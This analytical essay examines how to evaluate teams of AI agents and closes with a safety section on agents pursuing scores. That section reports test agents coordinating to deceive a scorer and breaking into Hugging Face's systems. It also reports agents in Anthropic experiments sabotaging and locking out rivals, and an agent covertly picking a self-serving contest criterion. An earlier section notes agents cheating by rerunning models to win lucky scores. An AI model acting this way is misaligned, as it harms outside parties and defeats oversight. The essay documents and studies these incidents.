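| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, the models could hardly reason. With larger token budgets, the single agent had the best average, but its lead over debate shrank from three points to less than one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate won on the harder set of questions at 5,000 tokens, by 47.0% to 41.9%. The scores alone support the conclusion that a single agent is usually about as good as a team, which is weaker than the claim in the paper's title.

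A stronger argument for the single agent is that it didn't use its whole token allowance. In one test with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 1,000-token limit, it wrote about 260 tokens per question, while the chain wrote about 530 and got fewer answers right. These figures are approximate because Google's service doesn't report thinking tokens precisely.

Tran and Kiela explain the result with the data processing inequality, a theorem about information. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that team members write from it. If I measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

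I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

The messages (M) can't contain more information about the answer than the material they came from (C). An agent that used C perfectly would therefore do at least as well as one that saw only M.

In practice, no model uses its input perfectly. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing some of the material with random words. The single agent did better when they replaced 30% of it, but the chain did clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences made both perform worse but did not change which one did better. A team may therefore be useful when one agent can no longer tell relevant material from misleading material, which could well happen in a project that lasts for weeks.

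The theorem has little bearing on open problems in mathematics. A conjecture's statement already determines whether it is true, so in this sense a solver has all the information from the start but lacks a way to work out the answer. The theorem doesn't establish whether one agent or fifty would find one sooner.

### Which tasks gained from a team and which lost

The widest comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, using agents that use tools and respond to what they find. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents worked apart and a final step joined their answers. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigned and checked work. In a decentralised team, agents debated as equals. A hybrid team had both a coordinator and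 direct discussion.

| Task | Single agent's score | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Finding information on websites | 31.8% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Work on a computer's command line | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
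| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

In financial analysis, one agent could read a company's official filings while a second followed the news and a third looked at the company's operations. A coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one at a time and often didn't get far enough with any of them.

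Crafting in the video game Minecraft gives a team no useful way to divide the work. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the wall. The first two jobs were unnecessary because the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

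Kim and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb, which is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. They fitted an equation to their results in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236b,

where b is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect becomes negative when b exceeds 0.17, which corresponds to about 45%. But the estimate of 0.040 is very uncertain and could plausibly be anything from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below that. The table has exceptions too. On office work, a single agent succeeded 63% of the time and a decentralised team still did slightly better. The general idea, that a team has less to add when one agent already does well, has more support than the exact figure.

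The budgets were tiny compared with those for open problems. An attempt used 4,800 reasoning tokens on average, while Claude's work on the zeta function took 31 million. A single agent took about 7 turns per attempt and a hybrid team about 44, so a team limited to the same 4,800 tokens would have had only about 110 per turn. In a long project, agents might need to spend a much smaller share of their tokens on messages.

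It's also unclear whether the budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues say they matched them, but report that hybrid teams achieved only a fifth as many successes per 1,000 tokens as single agents. The two succeeded about equally often overall, which implies that the hybrid teams used nearly five times as many tokens. If so, the losses are worse than they look because they occurred despite extra computing, which may also have contributed to some of the gains.

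The poor results for independent teams are not a good reason to avoid running many separate attempts at an open problem, because the final step in those teams joined the answers without checking which was right. A verifier would pick out a correct answer.

Larger and more varied teams did not always do better. When Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine agents, those running on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralised teams on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. They also mixed models in 13 teams that searched websites. Centralised teams that mixed strong and weak models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams with only the strong model, while decentralised ones scored 2 points higher.

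### Agents that do alignment research

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a test in which agents did real research and shared their results. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. In each of ten runs, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct a different fault in a small language model, such as deception or sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong).

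Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and had about half an hour on one graphics processor to train the model. A separate program scored the result. The agent then posted its method and score to a forum and a leaderboard, where the other four could build on it. This went on for up to 48 hours.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

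(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. A method that closed 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 1% on another would get √(0.64 × 0.01), or 8%, instead of 32.5%. They also disqualified methods that clearly harmed the model's general abilities.

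Each fault had one further benchmark that the agents never saw. On all ten of these held-out tests, the model trained with the top-ranked method did better than the original. Chen and colleagues then tried one leading method per fault on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. They also had another agent try to provoke the faults in open-ended conversations, and the trained models did better in almost every comparison.

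The check on general abilities was fairly loose. All ten chosen methods made the model worse at following detailed instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. They passed because the test was too small to distinguish a drop of that size from chance.

### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each of whom had worked on AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on one of the faults. The researchers had up to eight hours and covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

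Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was far from even. The human researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could test and revise a method about 150 times in a run. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. A researcher who had seen such a result might have fixed the problem within an hour.

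Choosing the best of 150 scores also overstates the agents' performance. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance typically shifted each score by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Some agents exploited this. Of the 1,601 methods in the study, 39 involved cheating, and in 26 of those the agent reran the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

The experiment shows that agents can find good methods cheaply when they can measure progress. Testing whether they are better at research than human researchers would require giving the humans the same tools, feedback and number of attempts.

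The evidence on sharing is weaker. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a single run on sycophancy, the score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. In another test, where they removed the survey of earlier research, the complete system scored 29.4%. The complete system's two scores therefore differed by about as much as the scores with and without the forum. The runs may have stopped at different points, but a difference that large means the experiment should be repeated.

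The agents converged here too. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach they knew from the literature. More variety wasn't associated with better scores. Runs that began with a human idea did no better than the rest, and neither did a run in which each of the five agents began with a different human idea. These faults may have had a good known approach that mostly needed refining, in which case convergence would do little harm. When two agents were added that could use only methods a judge considered novel, the winning method did much better in the open-ended conversations for one fault and worse for the other.

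### What a team adds, by type of task

Tran and Kiela think many of the reported advantages of teams come from extra computation, or from a single agent's poor use of its context. This explanation fits tasks where each step depends on the last, and questions whose relevant facts fit in one agent's context. In those cases, passing messages uses tokens and loses detail, as when the hidden-profile groups lost the facts they needed.

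Extra tokens alone can't explain why centralised teams gained 81% on the financial tasks. These teams may have used more tokens than single agents, but they did so in Minecraft too, where their score fell by half. Dividing the reading seems to have helped on the financial tasks because the parts were separate and an agent combined them afterwards.

Making many attempts helps on open problems with a verifier, because the verifier can pick out a correct answer if any attempt finds one. In Tran and Kiela's test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent answered 389 of 1,175 questions correctly and the chain of agents answered 337, but at least one of them was right on 461. A verifier that picked the right answer whenever there was one would have raised the score from the single agent's 33% to 39%. This would have required running both, and a second attempt by the single agent might have helped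 just as much.

For these problems, the dispute is whether agents that share their work do better than the same number of agents working separately with the same total number of tokens. CORAL comes closest to testing this, and its results favour sharing, although its sharing agents may have made more than twice as many attempts. Sharing is most likely to be worthwhile when one agent's unfinished work gives the next a better starting point, as it did with a faster program or a nearly valid arrangement of balls. It probably matters less in a search for software flaws, where one finding seldom leads to another and the agents mainly need to avoid looking in the same place.

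## How to compare approaches fairly

Many comparisons between approaches, including CORAL's test of sharing, are hard to interpret because the approaches differ in several ways at once. Six parts of an approach can affect its results: the model, the harness, the number of agents, the budget, human help, and access to competitors' results. To find out what one part contributes, an experimenter has to change it and keep the other five the same.

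| Part tested | First run | Second run | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model A | Model B | The harness may suit one model better |
| Harness | One prompt | Repeated drafts and criticism | The second run costs more unless both have the same limit |
| Number of agents | One agent with $300 | Ten agents with $30 each | $30 may be too little to finish anything |
| Budget | $300 | $3,000 | The agent may stop long before the money runs out |
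| Human help | None | An hour of a mathematician's advice | A different mathematician might help more |
| Access to others' results | Own scores only | Every competitor's solutions | The agent may not read them |

If each of the ten agents had $300, the experiment would change the budget as well as the number of agents. The result would still help someone decide whether to spend ten times as much, but it wouldn't show whether ten agents use the same budget better than one.

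Lee and colleagues ran nearly every model in its maker's own harness. This makes sense for a scientist choosing a product, because she would probably use the model and harness together. But it means GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 may come partly from OpenAI's harness. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is easier to interpret, since both models ran in that harness.

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) gave eight models the same simple harness. Each model wrote programs that played games against the other models' programs, with at most 30 steps and $1 to revise a program before each round. The paper also tested three of the models using a harness with more tools, in two games where their programs had to climb ladders of 58 and 264 human-written programs. No result moved by more than two places. The harness therefore mattered little for this task, though it could matter more for a long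 proof.

In another test, three models could read the previous version of their opponent's code. GPT-5's share of rounds won rose by 7.8 percentage points, although it opened that code in only 12.8% of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened it in 99.3% of rounds and did slightly worse than it had without access. These changes could easily be luck, because each pair of models played only ten matches of 15 rounds, and a model that wins one round of a match tends to win the next.

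Changing one part at a time can also miss how the parts interact. Suppose model A solves five problems with a single prompt and six with an elaborate harness, while model B solves three and eight. A comparison that uses only the single prompt will favor A, even though B solves more problems with the harness. Testing all four combinations takes twice as many runs but shows that the better model depends on the harness.

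### Gains on different problems

On EinsteinArena, the kissing number record rose from 593 to 604, an improvement of 1.9%. The Erdős minimum overlap record fell from 0.380876 to 0.380871, an improvement of 0.0013%. The first percentage is about 1,400 times the second, but the first result isn't necessarily 1,400 times harder to obtain or more important.

A percentage improvement depends partly on how the organisers defined the score. One problem asks for an arrangement of 16 points that minimises the ratio of the largest distance between any two points to the smallest. Bianchi and colleagues score the square of that ratio, which improved by 0.00028%. The same arrangement improved the ratio itself by half as much.

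The largest percentage gain among their records, 8.0%, is on the prime number theorem problem, where mathematicians have known the true limit since 1896.

When the best possible score is known, calculating how much of the remaining gap an entry closed can be more informative. The score for the second autocorrelation inequality can't exceed 1, so the improvement from 0.9610 to 0.9626 closed about 4% of the gap to 1. But nobody knows whether any function gets close to 1. If the true maximum is 0.963, the same improvement closed 80% of the gap.

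For a comparison across many problems, it is safer to count how often one approach beat the other by more than rounding errors or a repeated run could explain. Mathematicians can judge the problems' importance separately, and they should do so before the contest, because it is tempting to decide afterwards that a solved problem was never important. In March 2026, Epoch AI removed a problem from its list because no solution would be publishable in its own right, and the problem's page describes an AI-generated solution. In July it removed another that, in hindsight, wasn't notable enough. Both decisions may have been right, but they change the share of problems that AI has solved. An organiser can avoid confusion by reporting results on both the original and revised lists.

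A score can also leave out something that matters. The fastest version of Gemma no longer looked like the best once the organisers tested its answers.

### When a few problems decide the ranking

In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, Astra solved two of 68 Erdős problems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Both models attempted the same problems, so an exact paired test is suitable. The paired test ignores the 66 problems on which the models had the same result. If the models were equally good, each of the other two problems would be equally likely to have been solved by either model, so the same model would solve both half the time. The p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least this lopsided by luck, is therefore 0.5.

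Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they rule out luck. If two models differ on five problems and the same model does better on all five, p = 0.063. If it does better on six out of six, p = 0.031. In First Proof's June round, ProofCouncil passed two problems that ChatGPT failed, and ChatGPT passed one that ProofCouncil failed. A two-to-one split is as even as three problems allow, so p = 1.

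A p-value of 0.5 means that the results can't separate the two models, not that the models are equally good. Further attempts at the same problems can help separate them. Astra solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts, so its success there wasn't luck. If another model failed six times under the same conditions, the p-value for that problem would be about 0.002. That would be good evidence that Astra is better at problem 74, but the organisers would need results on more problems to support the claim that it is better at Erdős problems in general.

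When agents write on the same topics, the p-value for the difference between them can depend on which topics each agent passed, as well as how many. Each agent wrote 15 papers for Lee and colleagues, and 11 of Astra's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's passed every integrity question. The p-value for that difference is about 0.016 if Astra also passed on the four topics where Opus 5.5 did, and about 0.12 if those were the four topics where Astra failed. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on six topics, and the p-value for its difference from Astra is above 0.05 however the topics overlap. Lee and colleagues have released their data, so readers can check which topics each agent passed.

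With nine agents, there are 36 pairs to compare. Even if all nine were equally good, a threshold of 0.05 could produce one or two apparent differences by luck. A researcher interested in a particular pair should therefore name it before seeing the results.

A small p-value doesn't correct an unfair comparison. Four CORAL agents beat one agent on all 13 tasks (p = 0.0002), so luck is a poor explanation for the result. But the four agents also made more attempts, which could well explain why they won.

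### The cost of a solution

Astra's two successes in the 68-problem test cost $218 and $247, but these figures leave out the cost of the 66 failures. With a limit of $300 per attempt, the whole test would cost at most $20,400, or $10,200 per solution. Some attempts exceeded the limit because of the pricing error, but the corrected score counts only the problems Astra solved within it.

Including all the later attempts, Astra solved five problems for over $220,000, or over $44,000 each. Many of the later attempts repeated problems it had already solved. These repeats showed how reliable it was but couldn't add to the number of solved problems, so the higher cost per problem doesn't mean that Astra had become less efficient. Fourteen attempts succeeded in total, so the average cost per successful attempt was about $16,000.

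All of these figures are correct, but the one that includes failures and leaves out deliberate repeats is the best for estimating what a list of new problems would cost. Organisers could make such estimates easier, and show whether the best approach depends on the budget, by reporting how many problems each approach solved within $50, $100 and $300.

The budget should also include human time. Google's Co-Scientist is a system of agents that proposes research hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports that an expert spent less than an hour writing its instructions for a search for leukaemia treatments, and that choosing the best candidates took about three hours. At $150 an hour, the rate in Chen and colleagues' comparison with human researchers, four hours would cost $600, which could be more than the cost of the model for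 a cheap run.

Prices also change, so a cost in dollars soon goes out of date. If organisers publish the number of tokens as well, readers can recalculate the cost later.

### Ratings from head-to-head results

When there is no verifier and no earlier record, often the only evidence is which of two entries won. Organisers can turn such results into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

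P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If A and its opponent have equal strengths, each has a 50% chance of winning. If A's strength is higher by 1, its chance is about 73%. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Adding the same number to every strength changes none of the predictions, so the organisers have to fix a reference point. Yang and colleagues did this by making the strengths add up to zero.

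An Elo rating, familiar from chess, is the same strength on a different scale. Yang and colleagues multiplied each strength by 400 / ln 10, or about 174, and added 1,200. The formula then becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)).

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first in CodeClash with 1,389 points, and GPT-5 came second with 1,360. That 29-point difference means Claude should win about 54% of their matches. Qwen3 Coder came last with 952, and Claude should beat it about 93% of the time.

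The size of a rating gap doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Winning 7 of 10 matches puts a player 147 points ahead, and so does winning 70 of 100. If the two players were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven 34% of the time in 10 matches, but less than 0.01% of the time in 100. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) therefore checks whether its ratings fit the results better than a coin toss would.

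In CodeClash, Yang and colleagues ran 1,680 matches, ten for each pair of models in each of six games. They counted the winner of each match, not of each round, because the rounds of a match aren't independent. Even with this many matches, the ratings of the top two models have margins of error of about 17 and 18 points, so the 29-point gap between them is weak evidence that the first is better. When the researchers repeatedly drew new samples from their results, the same model came first 84% to 90% of the time, depending on the method.

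The choice of games also affected the ranking. In Core War, where programs try to disable each other in a simulated memory, Claude led GPT-5 by 442 points. In poker, GPT-5 led by 351 points. Without Core War, a simple average of the ratings in the other five games puts GPT-5 ahead, 1,432 to 1,382. Which model is better at such programming therefore depends on the games, and an organiser can decide the winner by choosing them.

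Ratings describe competitors only in relation to each other. Claude had a rating of 1,389 points but lost every round to an expert human's program. The rating model can't express such a result as a gap in points, because a larger gap always fits the result better. Organisers can make ratings more meaningful by including some fixed opponents of known quality at every level.

### The tournament inside Google's Co-Scientist

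Co-Scientist uses Elo ratings to choose between its own hypotheses. Some of its agents propose hypotheses for a research goal, and each hypothesis starts with 1,200 points. Another agent compares them in pairs, using a simulated debate of several turns for the leading hypotheses and a single, shorter comparison for weaker ones. It is more likely to pair similar hypotheses, and it gives priority to new and highly rated ones. Other agents then combine or revise the leading hypotheses, and the new versions also have to compete.

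In the usual Elo method, each match changes a rating by

K × (result − expected result),

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Suppose that K is 32 and a new hypothesis with 1,200 points beats one with 1,400. Its expected result was 0.24, so it gains about 24 points and the loser drops to 1,376. Yang and colleagues avoided updating ratings in this way because the outcome depends on the choice of K and the order of the matches.

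Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's later hypotheses had higher ratings than its earlier ones. Gottweis and colleagues interpret this as improvement, but acknowledge that the rating is "auto-evaluated and not based on independent ground truth". The agents that write hypotheses receive feedback from the debates, so they may have become better at writing hypotheses that the judge rates highly, whether or not those hypotheses are better.

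The researchers tested the rating on GPQA-Diamond, the same hard science questions that revealed the damage to the Gemma model. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. This supports using the ratings for questions with known answers, but a judge that recognises correct answers may not recognise a good new hypothesis.

Human experts ranked Co-Scientist and three other models from best (1) to worst (4) on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. If the experts had ranked the systems at random, each would have averaged about 2.5, and with only 11 goals a difference of 0.3 would not be unusual. Gottweis and colleagues call for larger studies. Their laboratory experiments, in which some of the proposed drugs acted on leukaemia cells, are better evidence that individual hypotheses were useful,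 though human experts had chosen which ones to test.

### Biased judges and circular results

Ratings reflect the biases of the judge that decides the matches. With a simple prompt, Co-Scientist's judge tended to favour the second of two hypotheses. If a judge chooses the second of two equally good ideas 60% of the time, an idea that is always shown second will gain a lead of about 70 points. The debate format reduced this bias. Organisers can also have the judge compare each pair in both orders.

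Reversing the order of two answers doesn't correct for a judge's preference for long or confident ones. *EvoSci* (2026), which presents a system for developing research ideas, tells its judge that a top AI conference accepted one of two ideas and rejected the other. The ranking then reflects what the judge predicts conferences will accept, which may put unusual ideas at a disadvantage.

Comparing ratings from different judges can show how much a rating depends on the judge. *AInstein* (2025), a study of whether language models can solve research problems from memory, used two sets of judgments. In one, GPT-OSS-120B led Mistral by 180 points, which implies that it would win 74% of comparisons. In the other, it led by 26 points, which implies 54%. GPT-OSS-120B came first in both sets, but its lead was large in one and negligible in the other.

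Even a perfect judge can't rank competitors that beat each other in a circle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 80% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same rating and wrongly predicts that every match is even. Core War players know this pattern well. Programs that bomb the memory tend to lose to programs that copy themselves, which tend to lose to programs that scan for opponents, which tend to lose to bombers.

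When results are circular, so that A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, the ranking also depends on who enters. If the owner of B enters ten copies of C, B wins most of its extra matches and rises to the top without improving. Readers could see this in a table of how each competitor did against every other, but not in a single column of ratings.

Ratings are therefore a last resort for open problems. If a program can confirm that an arrangement of 604 balls is valid, no judge is needed to decide whether it is better than an arrangement of 593.

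### Inferring who built on whose work

In an open contest, some of the credit for a winning solution may belong to the agents whose work it built on. EinsteinArena's agents didn't have to say which solutions they had started from, so Bianchi and colleagues inferred this from similarities between submissions.

They described each kissing arrangement with 140 numbers, such as how many pairs of balls formed certain angles and how close the coordinates were to whole numbers. After putting these numbers on comparable scales, they calculated the distance d between each pair of submissions and converted it into a similarity,

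s = e^(−d/m),

where m is the median distance between all pairs. Identical submissions have a similarity of 1, and two submissions at the median distance have about 0.37. For each submission, the method picks the most similar earlier one as its parent, provided that the similarity is at least 0.48, or 0.42 if both came from the same agent.

The threshold for linking submissions from different agents is fairly low. It is a similarity of 0.48, which means that the two submissions are about 27% closer together than the median pair. Bianchi and colleagues chose it by hand, because weaker similarities didn't seem enough to identify a specific parent. Whether two submissions are linked also depends on the other submissions. If many agents submit near-copies of one arrangement, the median distance shrinks, the similarity between every other pair falls, and some links may disappear.

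Similar submissions don't prove that one agent borrowed from another. Both agents may have started from AlphaEvolve's published solution, or they may be copies of the same model that tried the same method. The problem may also have few good solutions. For example, everyone who fits six identical coins around a seventh, with all six touching it, ends up with the same arrangement.

Agents can also borrow an idea without producing a similar solution. An agent might read about KawaiiCorgi's formula on the discussion board and use it on a completely different arrangement. The method would record no link, even though the idea was essential. It would also miss part of the history when an agent combined two earlier solutions, because it assigns each submission only one parent.

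Details that don't affect the score are often better evidence of copying. For example, the order in which a file lists 594 balls doesn't affect the arrangement. Two agents working separately would be very unlikely to list them in the same order unless they had generated them with the same systematic procedure. Bianchi and colleagues included some features that depend on the order, but only as supporting evidence. A matching order would suggest a common source but wouldn't show which agent copied the other.

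Organisers can avoid much of this guesswork by recording which solutions each agent downloads and asking it to name the ones it used. If they still need a similarity threshold, they could set it by comparing agents that had no access to each other's work. Any links found between these agents would be false, so the organisers could raise the threshold until such links became rare.

### Dividing the credit

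A lineage shows which contributions came earlier, but not how much each one mattered. One way to estimate that is to remove a contribution, rerun the rest and measure how much worse the result is. Gottweis and colleagues did this with Co-Scientist by disabling one agent at a time. Co-Scientist's precision on the GPQA questions fell from 75.4% to 70.9% without the agent that revises hypotheses.

Assigning credit by removing one contribution at a time can give too much or too little. The record, a valid arrangement of 594 balls, needed both a nearly valid arrangement and a way to make it exact. Without either one, there would have been no record, so this method gives each contribution full credit for it. If two agents had independently published the same nearly valid arrangement, removing either copy would change nothing, so neither agent would get any credit.

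The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids both problems. It adds the contributions one by one in every possible order and gives each the average improvement it makes when it is added. In the example with two identical arrangements and one method for making them exact, the method completes the record in four of the six orders, so it gets two-thirds of the credit and each arrangement gets one-sixth. But the calculation needs a result for every combination of contributions. Three contributions have eight combinations and 20 have more than a million, so with many contributions organisers would have to estimate the value from a sample.

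Rerunning an open contest is harder than rerunning Co-Scientist, because the agents belong to many owners and behave differently each time. The organisers could instead give a few agents the public record as it stood on a certain day, with one solution removed, and run them several times. Other agents might eventually find a replacement, in which case the removed solution's contribution would be the time and money it saved. If the agents needed $5,000 more on average to reach the same result without it, $5,000 would be a reasonable estimate of its value.

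Contributions from people are harder to remove, because a mathematician who has seen the answer can't attempt the problem afresh. Epoch AI relies heavily on how the people involved describe their own part. It also suggests counting solutions labelled "human + AI" as AI solutions when they have to be divided between humans and AI. It used to count them as human, so a chart that spans the change should use one rule throughout.

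### What a contest should publish

Epoch AI stopped showing failed AI attempts on its open-problems site in June 2026, and EinsteinArena never stored most of them. Without failures, nobody can calculate a success rate or a full cost per solution. To allow a fair comparison, a contest should publish:

- the original list of problems, with the date and reason for every change
- the exact model, harness, prompts and number of agents behind each entry
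- every attempt at every problem, including failures and repeats
- the tokens, money, running time and hours of human work that each attempt used
- all instructions and suggestions that people gave the agents during the run
- which other solutions each agent opened, and when
- the verifier, or the judge's instructions and the result of every comparison

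## Safety when many agents pursue a score

Complete records make comparisons fairer, and investigators need the same records when agents do harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had helped run the Gemma challenge a month earlier. Each agent was supposed to work alone for its own score, but the agents helped one another, and that help led to the attack. They weren't competing with each other, and the danger came mostly from how many there were and how long they ran unsupervised. The best evidence on rivalry between agents comes from much smaller experiments at Anthropic.

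### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can break into a program through a particular flaw. An agent shows that it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of secret text called a flag. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days, and tried to isolate them from one another.

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sent two people to OpenAI to investigate, together with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

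Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

Within hours, agents worked out how to produce correct flags without completing the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to disqualify any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. Hundreds began working on ways to deceive the scorer.

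In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR later studied their reasoning and concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI still describes the search for answers as a primary cause. The two explanations are compatible, because different agents gave different reasons, but METR's fits better because many agents already had their flags.

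The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have submitted the flags they had. According to OpenAI, the attack didn't improve their scores.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. The agents also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI says this didn't affect customers' data or its products. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI received its first alert on 19 July and connected its agents to the attack the next day.

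### How agents influenced each other

Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. The share of all agents that would join others in attacking a company could be lower, because most of the agents that found the board were already looking for a way to cheat. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents or more, at most 6% of them ever used the board.

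Once there, some agents put the group's aims ahead of their own by volunteering for experiments that would probably make them fail their tasks but would give the others information about the scorer. One agent with a large budget sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those sent while it was active.

Another agent hesitated because its instructions didn't cover attacks on outside companies. When a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the hesitant agent treated this as authorisation and continued, though it had no reason to think the other agent had any authority over it.

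OpenAI quotes several agents that called the attack unethical and left, and reports that a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. These refusals gave no lasting protection, because an attack by hundreds of agents can continue without the ones that object.

Running many agents on an open problem makes it more likely that one succeeds, but it also makes a rare accident more likely, even if the agents never communicate. If each of 20,000 independent agents has a one in 10,000 chance of escaping its restrictions, the chance that at least one escapes is about 86%. A safeguard that makes each agent a hundred times less likely to escape would lower that chance to about 2%, but with two million agents it would be back at 86%. A message board adds to the danger because it makes one agent's discovery available to all the others.

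METR believes the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. For instance, a lone agent can't deliberately fail its task to see how the scorer reacts and then use what it learned. But the group never found a general way to deceive the scorer, and METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

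### What the investigation could not establish

OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It had turned off the filters that block dangerous requests about computer security because the test was meant to measure what the models could do. Its monitoring of agents' reasoning didn't cover these runs, and it never intended to release the main model. In later tests, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran in ChatGPT's harness with its usual instructions. The July incident is good evidence of what can happen during testing, but these differences make it a poor guide to how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

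METR took no payment from OpenAI but used OpenAI's models for free in its analysis. The two organisations agreed on seven questions, one of which METR added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. It did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work, or the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

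The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and only six days on site. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR noticed no deliberate deception in the model's analysis but couldn't rule it out. At least 96 of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had created while testing ways to fool the scorer. The false entries that METR found were small and easy to spot, but more careful ones would have been harder to detect.

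Nobody outside OpenAI has rerun the test without the message board, so the records show that agents encouraged each other but not how many would have attacked somebody without the board. METR couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In experiments on rivalry between agents, researchers at Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. The agents had four hours, and only one could succeed. At first, none of them knew about the others. The researchers ran this setup 120 times with each of several Claude models.

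With every model, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's work, locked each other out of the system and disguised their own programs so that the others wouldn't shut them down. Some gave up, which left the most aggressive agent unopposed. In other runs, the agents realised that they were all just following different instructions, apologised, cleaned up and asked a human to decide.

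The outcome of the conflict depended heavily on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, all three agents agreed to a truce in about 118 of 120 runs (98%). In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent won by force or the conflict didn't end, and dozens of runs were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

The 98% figure measures only how the runs ended, so it makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some runs, one agent locked out the others and later reversed the lockout. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful actions like this sooner. In a system with real customers, an hour of sabotage would do damage even if the agents apologised afterwards.

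In several runs, Mythos 5 agents decided to settle the matter with a contest, to be won by the best-performing version of the program. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, expected to win. It looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and called the plan "self-serving but genuinely principled". In its private reasoning, it reminded itself not to be caught choosing a convenient measure. The other two agents lost and accepted the result, which meant abandoning what their users had asked for.

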